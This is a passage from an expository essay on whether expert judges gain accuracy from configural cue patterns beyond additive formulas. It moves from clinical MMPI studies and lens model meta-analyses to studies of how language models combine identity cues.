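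The gain arises because people aren't perfectly consistent. Goldberg mentions boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction as reasons a clinician may rate the same profile differently on different days. These errors add random variation to the ratings, which lowers their correlation with the diagnoses. When an analyst fits weights to hundreds of ratings, the errors largely cancel. The model keeps the clinician's average way of weighing the cues and applies it the same way every time.

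But besides random error, the model also discards any consistent pattern in the judgments that it cannot fit, whether or not the pattern is valid. Some researchers obscure this by calling Rs "consistency", and *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) even defines it as the reliability of the judgments. Rorer's multiplying program was perfectly reliable, yet its Rs was only 0.88. So when a model beats a judge, this shows only that what the model discarded had reduced accuracy overall. The discarded part may well have included useful patterns.

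A better replacement for the judge would remove her random error and keep the patterns. Suppose in the worked example 64% of the variance in her ratings is linear, 9% comes from patterns she applies consistently, and 27% is random error. Removing the error leaves the ratings' covariance with the outcome unchanged but cuts their variance from 1 to 0.73. Her accuracy then rises from 0.528 to 0.528/√0.73, or about 0.62, compared with 0.54 for the linear model.

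Averaging many judges' ratings cancels most of their random error but keeps the patterns they share. In Goldberg's data, the average of the 29 psychologists' ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a linear model of that average correlated 0.33. This difference of about 0.02 is the fairest estimate in the data of how much the judges' shared configural patterns improved accuracy. The result varied a lot between samples. The average's correlation was 0.11 higher than its model's in one sample and 0.11 lower in another, which had only 42 patients.

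### Judges in other fields

Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model results from 78 papers published between 1954 and 2006. The papers covered 259 task environments, meaning particular judgment tasks under particular conditions, and almost 320,000 individual judgments. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments. These are the averages from the 2007 version:

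| Component | Average |
|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy | 0.55 |
| G | 0.81 |
| Re | 0.79 |
| Rs | 0.80 |
| C | 0.05 |
| Accuracy of the model of the judge (G·Re) | 0.64 |

With these averages, the second term of the equation is about 0.02. The model's advantage over the judge is 0.09, three times what Goldberg found. But Karelaia and Hogarth didn't test the models on new cases, which they say is the only way to establish a model's validity.

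The average C of 0.05 probably underestimates C for expert judgment. Most of the environments were laboratory tasks, often with only two or three cues. Many of the experimental papers didn't report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero in those cases. They considered this reasonable because of how the experimenters had generated the data, but it means that many of the zeros come from tasks with no nonlinear relationships to find.

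C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, which would fit the clinicians' claim that experience teaches people to read patterns. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that expertise may let judges use nonlinear elements that a model of the judge can't capture. With the experts' averages, the first term of the equation is about 0.42 and the second is about 0.06.

Another of their comparisons suggests a different explanation. C averaged 0.13 when judges worked out the cue values themselves and 0.03 when the experimenter supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth think the first group relied on information missing from the researchers' formulas. Experts working with realistic material have more chances to do that, so their higher C could come from extra cues they simply add in. The averages don't show which explanation is right.

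Judges are sometimes more accurate than their models. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, analyzed 35 studies, excluding any in which judges got feedback or a chance to learn. Models were more accurate overall. In the 39 comparisons they list from medicine, business, education and psychology, the model was more accurate in 28, the judge was more accurate in ten, and they tied in one. The median advantage for the model was 0.04.

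Judges outperformed their models by the most in a study by Grebstein, in which people estimated patients' IQs from summaries of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Clinicians beat their models by 0.14 and 0.17, but five students beat theirs by 0.19, so clinical experience with patterns is an unlikely explanation. The study also included only 30 patients, which is very little data for estimating the weights of ten cues.

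### The case for valid patterns

The best evidence that clinicians gained something from nonlinear judgment comes from the same MMPI ratings that Goldberg used to show how well linear models do. C was positive for the typical psychologist, but it varied widely by sample. It was 0.17 and 0.19 in two of the seven samples and between −0.16 and 0.05 in the rest. In the sample with the highest value, which had 181 patients, each term of the equation contributed about 0.10, so half of the typical psychologist's accuracy of 0.20 came from something the linear formulas missed. The psychologist was more accurate than the linear model (0.13) in that sample, but less accurate than the five-scale sum (0.27).

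Einhorn also reported nonlinear accuracy in 1974, and later papers cite his result alongside Goldberg's, but it is almost certainly not independent evidence. According to Kaufmann and Wittmann, Einhorn's study had 29 clinicians judging 77 and 181 MMPI profiles, the same sizes as two of Goldberg's samples. The results are also close to Goldberg's. The clinicians beat their models by 0.05 on the 181 profiles and lost by 0.02 on the 77. Einhorn's other study does not support expert pattern reading. Three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from biopsy slides, and their judgments had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived.

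Neither Goldberg nor Einhorn identified the rules that made the psychologists' nonlinear judgment accurate. Ganzach tried to identify them in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making* (1998). He had found in 1995 that the psychologists' ratings depended on the scatter of the scores in a profile, so he tested whether scatter also helped predict the actual diagnosis.

Ganzach measured scatter separately for the five scales associated with psychosis and for four scales associated with neurosis, each time as the spread of the scales around their own average. He had reason to expect scatter to help predict the diagnosis, because under the diagnostic system of the time, one strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis. A patient with clear signs of mania counted as psychotic even without signs of paranoia or schizophrenia. So of two patients with the same total on the psychotic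 scales, the one with more scatter might be more likely to be psychotic.

He compared a regression formula that used Goldberg's five scales with one that added the two scatters. He fitted both formulas to 402 other patients, whose profiles Meehl and Dahlstrom had published in 1960, and tested the formulas on Meehl's 861. Then he swapped the two groups and repeated the test.

| Fitted to | Tested on | Five scales | Five scales plus scatter |
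|---|---|---|---|
| 402 patients | 861 patients | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 861 patients | 402 patients | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The gains of 0.02 and 0.04, or about two and three percentage points of variance explained, are on patients not used for fitting. Ganzach took the scatter rules from earlier research on the judges instead of trying many rules and keeping the ones that worked. He also correlated each scatter with what the five-scale formula missed. Psychotic scatter correlated at 0.14 among the 861 patients and 0.17 among the 402. Neurotic scatter correlated more weakly, at −0.07 and −0.04, and the −0.04 wasn't statistically significant.

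The diagnoses may have depended on the test, because the clinic's staff had seen some patients' MMPI profiles before diagnosing them. If the staff read profiles the way the 29 psychologists did, scatter would predict the diagnosis only because it had influenced the diagnosis. Ganzach therefore looked separately at 300 patients who had been diagnosed without the MMPI. Psychotic scatter correlated 0.12 with the residuals both in this group and among the patients whose profiles the staff had seen. Neurotic scatter correlated −0.16 with the residuals among the patients diagnosed without the MMPI and zero among the others. So the staff's use of the test doesn't explain the result.

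Ganzach also found that psychologists who gave more weight to scatter had higher values of C, with a correlation of 0.57 for psychotic scatter. Together, the weights on the two scatters accounted for about 38% of the differences in C among the 29 psychologists. This is good evidence that scatter, or something closely related to it, was part of what the psychologists knew and their linear models left out.

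It is weaker evidence that they gained from interactions between cues, since extra weight on extreme single scores can also look like an effect of scatter. The two scatters also draw on five scales that Goldberg's sum leaves out, so some of the gain could come from the information in those scales and not from the way the scores combine. The best weighted sum of all 11 scales also reaches 0.46 on the 861 patients, though it had an advantage because it was fitted to them.

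The psychologists' use of patterns wasn't always helpful either. Ganzach's 1995 study had found a third scatter rule in their ratings, based on the spread across the neurotic and psychotic scales together. That rule helped predict their ratings but not the actual diagnosis.

Ganzach argued that small gains can still be valuable when a formula guides decisions about a large population. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, adding scatter to the five scales would produce between one and two more correct classifications per hundred patients. Replacing the typical psychologist with the five-scale sum would produce about seven more.

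## Why additive rules lose so little when cues interact

The scatter rules that Ganzach found in Meehl's data were probably valid, but they added only one or two correct diagnoses per hundred patients. Such gains are small mostly because a weighted sum closely approximates many interactions, and analysts need a great deal of data to estimate the part it misses.

### How closely a sum approximates a pattern

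Suppose an outcome occurs only when two yes-no cues are both present. The cues are independent, and each is present in half of all cases. Neither cue has any effect without the other. With 1 for present and 0 for absent, the weighted sum with the smallest squared error is:

prediction = ½X₁ + ½X₂ − ¼

The additive rule predicts −0.25 when neither cue is present, 0.25 when one is, and 0.75 when both are. The true values are 0, 0 and 1, so every prediction is off by 0.25 and the average squared error is 0.0625. The outcome occurs in a quarter of cases, so its variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The error is a third of that variance, so the rule explains the other two thirds.

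An additive rule does well here because each cue makes the outcome more likely on average. The outcome never occurs when the first cue is absent and occurs half the time when it is present. The rule captures these average effects and misses only the interaction between the cues.

If each cue is present with probability p, the best sum explains 2p/(1+p) of the variance, and the variance it misses is [p(1−p)]².

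| Each cue present | Both present | Share of variance the sum explains | Variance the sum misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 95% | 0.008 |
| 50% | 25% | 67% | 0.063 |
| 20% | 4% | 33% | 0.026 |
| 10% | 1% | 18% | 0.008 |

As the cues become rarer, the sum misses a larger share of the variance, but the total variance also shrinks when each cue is present less than half the time. The sum misses the most variance in absolute terms when each cue is present exactly half the time.

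Variance explained also understates how well the sum classifies cases. In every row, the sum gives its highest score to the cases with both cues, so a suitable cutoff classifies every case correctly. Many studies report the AUC, the chance that a rule scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The sum's AUC is 1 in every row, so a study using AUC would find no gain from knowing the interaction.

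Dawes writes in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that sums work well when each cue can be scaled so that higher values predict a higher outcome, whatever the values of the other cues. He calls such relationships "conditionally monotone". The both-cues outcome meets this condition, but crossovers such as Meehl's two-item example do not.

The Yntema and Torgerson experiment from the previous section is an extreme case of the condition. Dawes gives the correct answer as ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are an object's values for size, shape and shade. Every term is a product, yet the sum i + j + k correlated 0.97 with the correct answer.

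For three independent cues with mean m and variance v, the sum explains 4m²/(4m² + v) of the variance in this formula. If each cue takes the values 1 to 6 equally often, m is 3.5 and v is about 2.9, so the sum explains 94% of the variance (a correlation of 0.97). If the values ran from −2.5 to 2.5 instead, m would be zero and the sum would explain nothing. Raising i always raises the answer when the values are positive, by an amount that depends on j and k, but when the values are centred on zero, j + k can be negative, and raising i then lowers the answer.

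### Rare combinations and the broken leg

When each cue is present in 10% of cases, the best additive rule predicts only 0.19 for a case with both cues, although the outcome is certain. A judge who knows the pattern can predict those cases much better, but they make up only 1% of the total, so always predicting "no" would be right 99% of the time.

Meehl's Professor Glotz, whose broken leg overrides every other reason to expect him at the cinema, is an extreme example. An additive formula could handle the broken leg by giving it a negative weight so large that no combination of the other cues could outweigh it. But nobody can list every such fact in advance, and past records contain too few examples of each to estimate a weight.

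A person who can recognize a broken leg has an advantage over the formula, but needless overrides can easily erase it. Suppose the formula is right on 90% of ordinary Fridays, and Glotz has a broken leg one Friday in a hundred. Overriding the formula on that Friday gains one correct prediction. Overriding it on an ordinary Friday makes a correct prediction wrong nine times in ten and corrects an error once in ten, for an average loss of 0.8 correct predictions. With one needless override for every real broken leg, the person gains only 0.2 correct predictions per hundred Fridays, and with two, the person does worse than the formula.

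People may still abandon a formula because of rare failures. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried Goldberg's five-scale sum and gave it up because it made obvious errors. A rule that ignores rare, decisive facts will make such errors even if it is more accurate than the staff on average.

Average accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Suppose that in a hundred cases a formula is wrong on 30 ordinary ones and on one rare one where a mistake does 50 times as much harm. The rare case then accounts for more than 60% of the total harm. Critics of Dawes made this argument in general terms about diagnosing psychosis, and he replied that they had not proposed any actual values for the harm of each mistake under which clinicians would do better. That is a fair answer to a vague objection, but where the harms are known, a comparison should include them.

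### Adding without estimating the weights

An additive rule can do well even without the best weights. Dawes calls a linear model "improper" if its weights come from anything other than the best fit to the outcome. In the simplest kind, the analyst converts the cues to a common scale, reverses those that predict lower outcomes, and gives each cue a weight of 1.

The table below gives correlations with the outcome from four of the comparisons Dawes reports. For the random weights, he and Bernard Corrigan drew 10,000 sets per task and kept only the direction of each cue.

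| Outcome | Typical judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Weights matter little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to be highly correlated. If X and Y are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a covariance of 4 and variances of 5, so they correlate 0.80 even though each gives double weight to a different cue. The correlation is even higher when the cues are positively correlated.

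Equal weights can beat fitted ones because fitted weights contain error. According to Dawes, regression weights usually predict new cases less accurately than equal weights when there are fewer than 15 to 20 cases per cue. The student grade data had only nine cases per cue (90 people and ten cues). Meehl's data had 861 patients and 11 scales, and regression did much better there. Equal weights also do badly if the analyst includes the wrong cues. Goldberg's equally weighted sum reached 0.44 on the same patients by using only five of the 11 scales.

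Sometimes a single cue is enough. In a study by Libby, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time on average. Dawes points out that one of the ratios, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly on its own, although choosing the best ratio after seeing the outcomes is an advantage the officers didn't have.

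Dawes concludes that experts are much better at choosing and coding cues than at combining them. In the Hodgkin's disease study, for example, a regression on the features the pathologists coded from the slides predicted how long patients lived, but the pathologists' own overall ratings did not.

### Why interactions are hard to find in field data

To use an interaction, an analyst also has to estimate its weight, which is harder than estimating a single cue's weight, partly because of measurement error. A cue's reliability is the share of its variance that reflects true differences between people. Suppose two cues are independent and centred on zero, and each has a reliability of 0.8. The variance of their product is then the product of their variances, and the same holds for the true scores, so the product's reliability is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If true scores explain 5% of the variance in an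 outcome, measured scores explain 4% for a single cue but only 3.2% for the product.

McClelland and Judd (1993), in *Statistical Difficulties of Detecting Interactions and Moderator Effects*, give another reason, which would apply even if every measurement were perfect. Interactions are harder to detect when few cases have extreme values on both cues. Psychologists often find interactions in experiments but seldom in field data, where a typical interaction accounts for 1% to 3% of the variance. McClelland and Judd simulated both kinds of study, with 100 cases each, the same true interaction, and the same amount of random error in the outcome. In the experiments, the cases were split equally among the four combinations of extreme values on the two cues. In the field studies, the values followed bell curves within the same range, so most cases were near the middle on both cues. They detected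 the interaction in 74% of the experiments but only 9% of the field studies.

The difference comes from how much the product of the two cues varies after we account for the individual cues. If the cues are independent, this is the variance of one times the variance of the other. It was 1 × 1 = 1 in the experiments and about 0.05 in the field studies, so a field study would have needed about 1,900 cases to match the precision of an experiment with 100. The [p(1−p)]² in the both-cues example is the same quantity, because a yes-no cue has a variance of p(1−p). So interactions are hard to detect in the same populations where an additive rule loses little by ignoring them.

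McClelland and Judd's example from real data is a study of problem behaviour in 1,646 adolescents, each of whom had up to six risk factors and up to seven protective factors. With no protective factors, each added risk factor raised the predicted problem score by 8.7 points. Each protective factor lowered this effect by 1.23 points, so with all seven the risks had almost no effect. Under the study's theory, protection could cancel a risk but not reverse it, so the interaction was about as strong as it could be. Yet it explained only 1% of the variance left unexplained by the rest of the model.

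Few of these adolescents had extreme numbers of both risk and protective factors. McClelland and Judd calculated that 65 adolescents, divided equally among the four extreme combinations, would have been enough to estimate the interaction just as precisely. For someone with six risk factors, having all seven protective factors instead of none lowers the predicted score by about 62 points, but there were too few such people to affect average accuracy much.

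Interactions that only weaken an effect are especially hard to confirm. Rohrer and Arslan (2021) note that detecting them takes surprisingly large samples, and that some evidence suggests published interactions replicate less often than other findings. For example, suppose a cue's effect is 1 in one group and 0.5 in another of the same size. The average effect is 0.75 and the difference is 0.5, but the standard error of the difference is twice that of the average. The difference is therefore only a third as large relative to its standard error, so a study needs nine times as many people to detect it equally well.

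Analysts who don't know which cues interact also have to try many pairs, and ten cues make 45. In ordinary regression with many more cases than weights, each additional weight increases the squared error on new cases by roughly 1/n of the unexplained variance, where n is the number of cases used for fitting. With 1,000 cases, 45 products add about 4.5%, so they improve predictions only if they truly explain more than that. By chance alone, they also appear to explain about 4.5% of the remaining variance in the original cases. Because of this overfitting, a pattern rule can fit old cases well and fail on new ones.

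### Flexible and simple models on the same coded data

Machine learning methods such as neural networks and ensembles of decision trees can find interactions without an analyst naming them in advance. They also have ways of limiting overfitting that ordinary regression lacks. Researchers have often compared them with simple models that use the same coded variables. In 2019 Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed such comparisons in medicine and found that, in the studies at low risk of bias, machine learning had no average advantage over logistic regression.

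The best-known contest outside medicine was the Fragile Families Challenge, with results published in 2020. Hundreds of researchers used survey data on children from birth to age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15. The best entries were only modestly more accurate than a linear regression with four variables chosen by an expert.

The Challenge left open whether those six outcomes were unusual. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) therefore predicted 484 outcomes from the same survey, in areas such as education, health, money and relationships. The survey follows children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000 and deliberately includes many with unmarried parents. The researchers used 2,121 families and set aside an equal number for a later check. After cleaning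 the data, they had more than 15,000 possible cues.

For each outcome, they tried up to 340 pipelines, each combining a method for scaling the data, a method for selecting between 1 and 50 cues, and one of 17 types of model. With different settings, they tested as many as 15,160 models per outcome. They chose the best pipeline on one part of the data and measured its accuracy on another, so that a pipeline that did well by chance would not look more accurate than it was. For the outcomes that both studies covered, the results were similar to the Challenge's winning scores.

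The measure was R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone. The winning pipeline's median R² across outcomes was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes its R² was zero or below. Cantrell and colleagues compared it with a regression on the one cue with the strongest linear association with the outcome, and found a median gain of 0.01. In the most predictable tenth of outcomes, the median R² was 0.35 and the median gain was only 0.06.

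| Outcome at age 15 | One cue | Winning pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver married to the youth's other biological parent | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Youth's height, as measured | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Caregiver's other biological children in the household | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Youth's waist measurement | 0.48 | 0.40 |

Even the large gains in this table don't show that interactions helped. For height, the single cue was the child's sex. When the researchers included a second cue, the child's height percentile at age nine, a simple model that added the two cues together also reached 0.62, matching the best of thousands of models.

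The one-cue benchmark won on 31% of outcomes, even though it was one of the candidate pipelines. Cantrell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of choosing the best pipeline from limited data, a choice that can also overfit.

The winning pipelines could use more cues, curved effects and interactions, so the median gain of 0.01 is the combined gain from all three. This is strong evidence that standard methods gain little from interactions in survey data of this size. But it doesn't rule out useful interactions, because the pipelines selected cues by how strongly each was associated with the outcome on its own. This screen would usually remove cues that matter only in combination, such as the two items in Meehl's example.

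The results come from one survey, with six years between the cues and the outcomes. Cantrell and colleagues think flexible models might gain more from government registers, which cover far more people. They did not test newer methods, such as neural networks pretrained on many tables of data, or models that take text as input.

### When configural rules have an advantage

Configural rules do better when the cues are negatively correlated. *Using Computers to Make Judgments* (1995) links the success of configural rules partly to such correlations. It also examines how common these correlations are and whether interaction terms help when schizophrenia is diagnosed from psychiatrists' symptom ratings.

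A simple calculation shows why the correlation matters. Suppose one strong symptom is enough for a diagnosis, so that severity depends on the higher of two symptom scores. If the scores follow bell curves with equal means and variances, the share of the variance in severity that a sum can explain depends on how they correlate:

| Correlation between scores | Variance a sum explains |
|---|---|
| +0.5 | 89% |
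| 0 | 73% |
| −0.5 | 48% |
| −0.8 | 23% |

When scores on the two symptoms are positively correlated, people who score high on one tend to score high on the other, so the total is a good guide to the higher score. When the scores are negatively correlated, people who score high on one symptom usually score low on the other, so most people have similar totals and the total is little help in identifying who has a severe symptom.

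Meehl's patients were an unfavourable group for pattern rules because their scores on the psychotic scales tended to rise together. The diagnostic system did treat one strong psychotic symptom as sufficient, but Ganzach reports that all ten correlations among the five psychotic scales were positive, from 0.23 to 0.65. The mania and schizophrenia scales, which he uses to illustrate the scatter rule, correlated 0.33. At that correlation, the sum of the two scores explains about 85% of the variance in the higher one.

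Selection can make correlations more negative. If a university admits applicants whose test scores and grades add up to a high enough total, students with low test scores needed high grades to get in. The two cues may be negatively correlated among its students even if they are positively correlated among applicants.

Very large samples also favour configural rules, because they reduce the error in estimating each interaction. With 100,000 cases, estimating 45 products adds only about 0.05% to the error on new cases, so even weak interactions can improve predictions. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, studied a French motor insurance dataset with 179,000 records in the evaluation set alone. Adding interactions to an additive model of claim rates improved its fit. For example, the effect of a vehicle's age on claims depended on its brand. The model used a logarithmic scale,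 so these interactions don't arise just because risks multiply.

### Checking an interaction on separate data

A flexible model fits noise as well as signal, so it shows some interaction between nearly every pair of cues. Gao and Sun propose a method called LENS for deciding which interactions to keep. The analyst divides the data into three parts, trains one model on the first and another of the same type on the second, and compares their interactions using the third.

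To measure an interaction in a model, the analyst sets the two cues to chosen values in real records, leaves everything else unchanged, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for every combination of values gives a table. From each cell, the analyst subtracts the row's mean and the column's mean, then adds back the overall mean. If the two cues' effects simply add, every cell is now zero, even when each effect is curved. The table below shows this calculation for a made-up example from Gao and Sun.

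| First cue | Prediction, second cue low | Prediction, second cue high | Remainder, low | Remainder, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | +6.7 | −6.7 |
| 2 | 90 | 110 | +6.7 | −6.7 |
| 3 | 70 | 130 | −13.3 | +13.3 |

The second cue adds 20 in the first two rows and 60 in the third. If the last prediction were 90 instead of 130, all the remainders would be zero.

The analyst then computes the same remainders for the second model and measures how much of the first model's pattern they reproduce. The result is 100% if the two sets match, 50% if the second model has the same pattern at half the strength, and about zero if the patterns are unrelated. In the insurance data, the strongest interaction in the first model was between vehicle age and brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of it. The interaction between vehicle age and region ranked fifth, so an analyst who kept the five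 strongest pairs would have included it, but the second model reproduced only 3% of it.

LENS also requires the reproduced pattern to reach a minimum strength, including at least 2% of the spread in the model's predictions, because two models can reach a high percentage by agreeing on a pattern too weak to matter. It then corrects for the number of pairs tested. On ten artificial problems with known interactions, LENS found 91% of the interactions large enough to matter and selected no false pairs, while a competing method found 45%.

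Replication guards against noise, but not against errors that both models share. When two cues are correlated, a learning method may repeatedly assign an effect to the wrong pair, and LENS will keep that pair. An interaction can also replicate without improving predictions much. Measuring the gain requires comparing models with and without the interaction on new cases. On two credit datasets, LENS selected only a few pairs, and adding them to an additive model either left its accuracy unchanged or improved it slightly.

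## Whether language models combine cues configurally

The models that gained so little from interactions in survey data used variables that researchers had already coded. A language model reads the description of a person directly, and its design allows it to do more than add up the cues. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks whose layers each contain two steps. The attention step passes information between the words of a text, and the feed-forward step then processes the information at each word separately. Either step can make the effect of one cue depend on another.

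### How one word changes the effect of another

A description of a man who sleeps four hours a night suggests ordinary tiredness if he also has a newborn baby, but mania if he has just spent his savings on a business he thought of yesterday.

In the attention step, the network compares each word fragment with the ones before it. It multiplies numbers derived from one fragment's internal state by numbers derived from the other's, and the sum of these products is a match score. It turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses the shares to average the information from the earlier fragments:

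new information = a₁V₁ + a₂V₂ + … + aₖVₖ

Here V is the information from a fragment and a is its share. The formula adds up the information from the fragments, but each share depends on the words themselves, so the remark about sleep can count heavily in one description and hardly at all in another. Because the shares add up to 1, a new cue that takes a large share leaves less for the others. The averaging rule that fitted Birnbaum's results has the same property.

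The feed-forward step multiplies the numbers in an internal state by weights, adds them up, and passes each sum through a function that isn't a straight line. The simplest such function replaces negative sums with zero. If X₁ and X₂ are 1 when a cue is present and 0 when it is absent, then

max(0, X₁ + X₂ − 1)

is 1 when both cues are present and 0 otherwise. One such unit is also enough for Meehl's two-item problem, because X₁ + X₂ − 2·max(0, X₁ + X₂ − 1) is 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they match.

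A language model has thousands of these units in each layer, but training may still produce a model whose judgments of people are close to a weighted sum of the cues.

### The interaction contrast

To test for an interaction, a researcher writes four versions of a description: one with cue A, one with cue B, one with both and one with neither. Everything else stays the same. If f is the model's rating, the interaction is:

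f(A,B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

For example, suppose a model rates a person's risk at 2 with neither cue, 4 with A alone, 5 with B alone, and 9 with both. A adds 2 points and B adds 3, so the rating with both would be 7 if the cues were additive. The interaction contrast is 9 − 4 − 5 + 2 = 2, which is how far the actual rating exceeds 7. A contrast of zero means that the cues add on this rating scale, though they may not on another.

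This test is easier to run on a language model than on a person, because a model can answer each prompt without having seen the others. A person who reads four versions of the same description will notice what changed and may try to be consistent. The test doesn't use outcomes, so it can't show whether an interaction makes the model more accurate.

### How false interactions arise

A single contrast is unreliable because it combines four ratings, each with its own random error. If these errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1 point, the contrast has an error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Researchers can remove most random variation by setting the model's temperature to zero, since temperature controls how randomly the model chooses among likely answers. But this doesn't remove the effects of wording. The phrase for cue A may read oddly beside the phrase for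 cue B, and the odd phrasing will then affect the rating every time. Researchers therefore have to average the contrast over many descriptions and several wordings.

Rating scales can also produce interactions. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model whose underlying score is 2.2 and whose answer changes from 2 to 3 once the score passes 2.5. If each of two cues adds 0.2, either one alone brings the score to 2.4 and the answer stays at 2. Together they bring it to 2.6 and the answer becomes 3. The interaction contrast is 3 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 1, even though the cues' effects on the underlying score add exactly.

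Testing more pairs produces more false positives. Rahul and colleagues tested 738 pairs of identity labels in each model. At the usual 5% threshold, about 37 pairs would show a significant interaction by chance in a model that only added the labels' effects.

They also criticize the standard test for intersectional bias, which is different treatment of people who belong to several groups. Audits often report an interaction if the model's answers about a combination of groups are farther from a reference point than its answers about either group alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher than men on anxiety, and Muslims 4 points higher than Hindus on depression. If these effects add without interacting, its ratings of a Muslim woman are 5 points from its ratings of a Hindu man (the square root of 3² + 4²). The audit would still report an interaction, because 5 is larger than both 3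 and 4.

### Thirteen models rating personas

Rahul and colleagues generated 10,000 descriptions of imaginary Indian people, combining gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste. They assigned these attributes independently, except that religion had to fit the person's caste. Each person appeared in one of 50 everyday scenes, such as a ferry landing, and models rated them on 82 questionnaire items about personality, anxiety and depression. The main results cover 13 models with published weights.

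For each model, the researchers fitted an additive formula with a weight for every label, then measured the gap between the average answer for each pair of labels and the formula's prediction. To see how large a gap chance could produce, they made 2,000 artificial datasets that kept the additive prediction for every person but randomly reversed the sign of the difference between that prediction and the actual answer. An interaction shifts the answers for everyone with the same pair of labels in the same direction, so random reversals cancel it and leave the effects of single labels intact. The researchers counted a pair only if its standardized gap was larger than the largest standardized gap in 95% of the artificial datasets.

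The standard audits instead shuffle the labels among people, which removes the effects of single labels as well as any interaction. As a result, almost any pair of labels that matter individually will look unusual. The table compares the two methods on the nine trait scores that summarize the questionnaires.

| Result | Standard criterion, shuffled labels | Additive baseline |
|---|---|---|
| False pairs per artificial dataset with no interactions | 66.1 | 0.09 |
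| Share of planted interactions found | 48% | 84% |
| Pairs found in the 13 models' real answers, average | 52 (7.1%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Only about nine pairs per model appeared on both lists. Much of the intersectional bias reported in such audits could therefore be two separate biases added together, and the audits also miss real interactions.

The clearest interactions were between gender identity and sexual orientation. For personas who were both transgender and queer, all 13 models produced scores that differed from the sum of the two labels' separate effects. With the original wording, the models usually gave these personas higher extraversion scores and lower anxiety scores than that sum predicted. The differences on single traits were small. A typical model's anxiety score was 0.28 points below the additive prediction on a scale from 0 to 21.

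Rahul and colleagues then reworded all the prompts. The main pairs still interacted in most models, but the reduction in anxiety persisted in only a few. This is good evidence that the models don't treat these labels additively, but weak evidence that they follow a stable rule about what the combination means. About half of all the pairs they had identified reappeared in a new sample of personas.

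The researchers also used the four-version test on a few pairs, changing only two labels in each description. The interaction between "transgender person" and "queer" appeared again in all 13 models, and was about five times as large as the interaction in a comparison pair that they expected to show little. The test also revealed an interaction between caste and class that the main analysis had missed for lack of data. In 12 of the 13 models, changing a rich Brahmin to a poor working-class Dalit produced a larger interaction than the comparison pair.

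The 3% figure therefore understates how many pairs interact. It also isn't comparable with the 5% and 7% that Slovic found for his brokers, because those were shares of the variance in the ratings, while the 3% is the share of pairs with a detectable interaction.

### Cues that a conversation only implies

People seldom list their identities for a reader, so stated labels are an unusual kind of cue. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied cues that conversations only imply, such as slang or a mention of Kwanzaa. Each conversation ended with a request for five film recommendations. They compared the recommendations with those given after a matched conversation without identity cues, using five models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

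Researchers combined two kinds of identity by giving the model two cues of each kind. For the single-identity versions, they replaced one pair of cues with neutral remarks. They then measured how much the plots of the recommended films differed from those recommended after the neutral conversation. The difference with both identities present was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the differences with each identity alone.

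Part of that shortfall could come from the measure. A distance can't be negative, and even an irrelevant change to a conversation may change some of the films on the list. Suppose any change shifts the list by 0.10 and each identity adds another 0.10. Each identity alone would then produce a shift of 0.20, and the two together would produce 0.30. That is 25% less than 0.40, the sum of the two separate shifts, even though the effects of the identities add exactly.

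The interaction contrasts are better evidence because they measure the share of recommended films associated with an identity and can be positive or negative. In Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, cues suggesting a Black rather than a White user raised the share of films associated with race by 0.26 when other cues suggested a woman, but by 0.10 when they suggested a man. Such interactions were uncommon, as only 12 contrasts survived correction for multiple testing across the main experiments, and they differed from model to model.

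Yan and colleagues also examined the models' internal states. For each conversation, they subtracted the internal state after the neutral version from the state after the version with cues, which gives a list of differences, or vector. They then tried to reproduce the vector for two identities from the vectors for each one alone:

v(A,B) ≈ α·v(A) + β·v(B)

If the internal effects added, α and β would both be 1 and the fit would be perfect. For race and gender in Llama-3-8B, the average weights were 0.84 and 0.80. Across models and pairs of identities, the best combination left an error about 35% as long as the vector. With vectors from a different conversation, the error was about 90% as long. So the internal states combine roughly linearly, but the linear fit leaves a substantial part unexplained.

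A model can combine cues additively in its internal state and still give answers that aren't additive. It turns that state into probabilities and then lists particular films, so a small change can replace one title with another. Yan and colleagues leave open whether the shortfall arises in these last steps or in the part of the internal state that addition doesn't explain.

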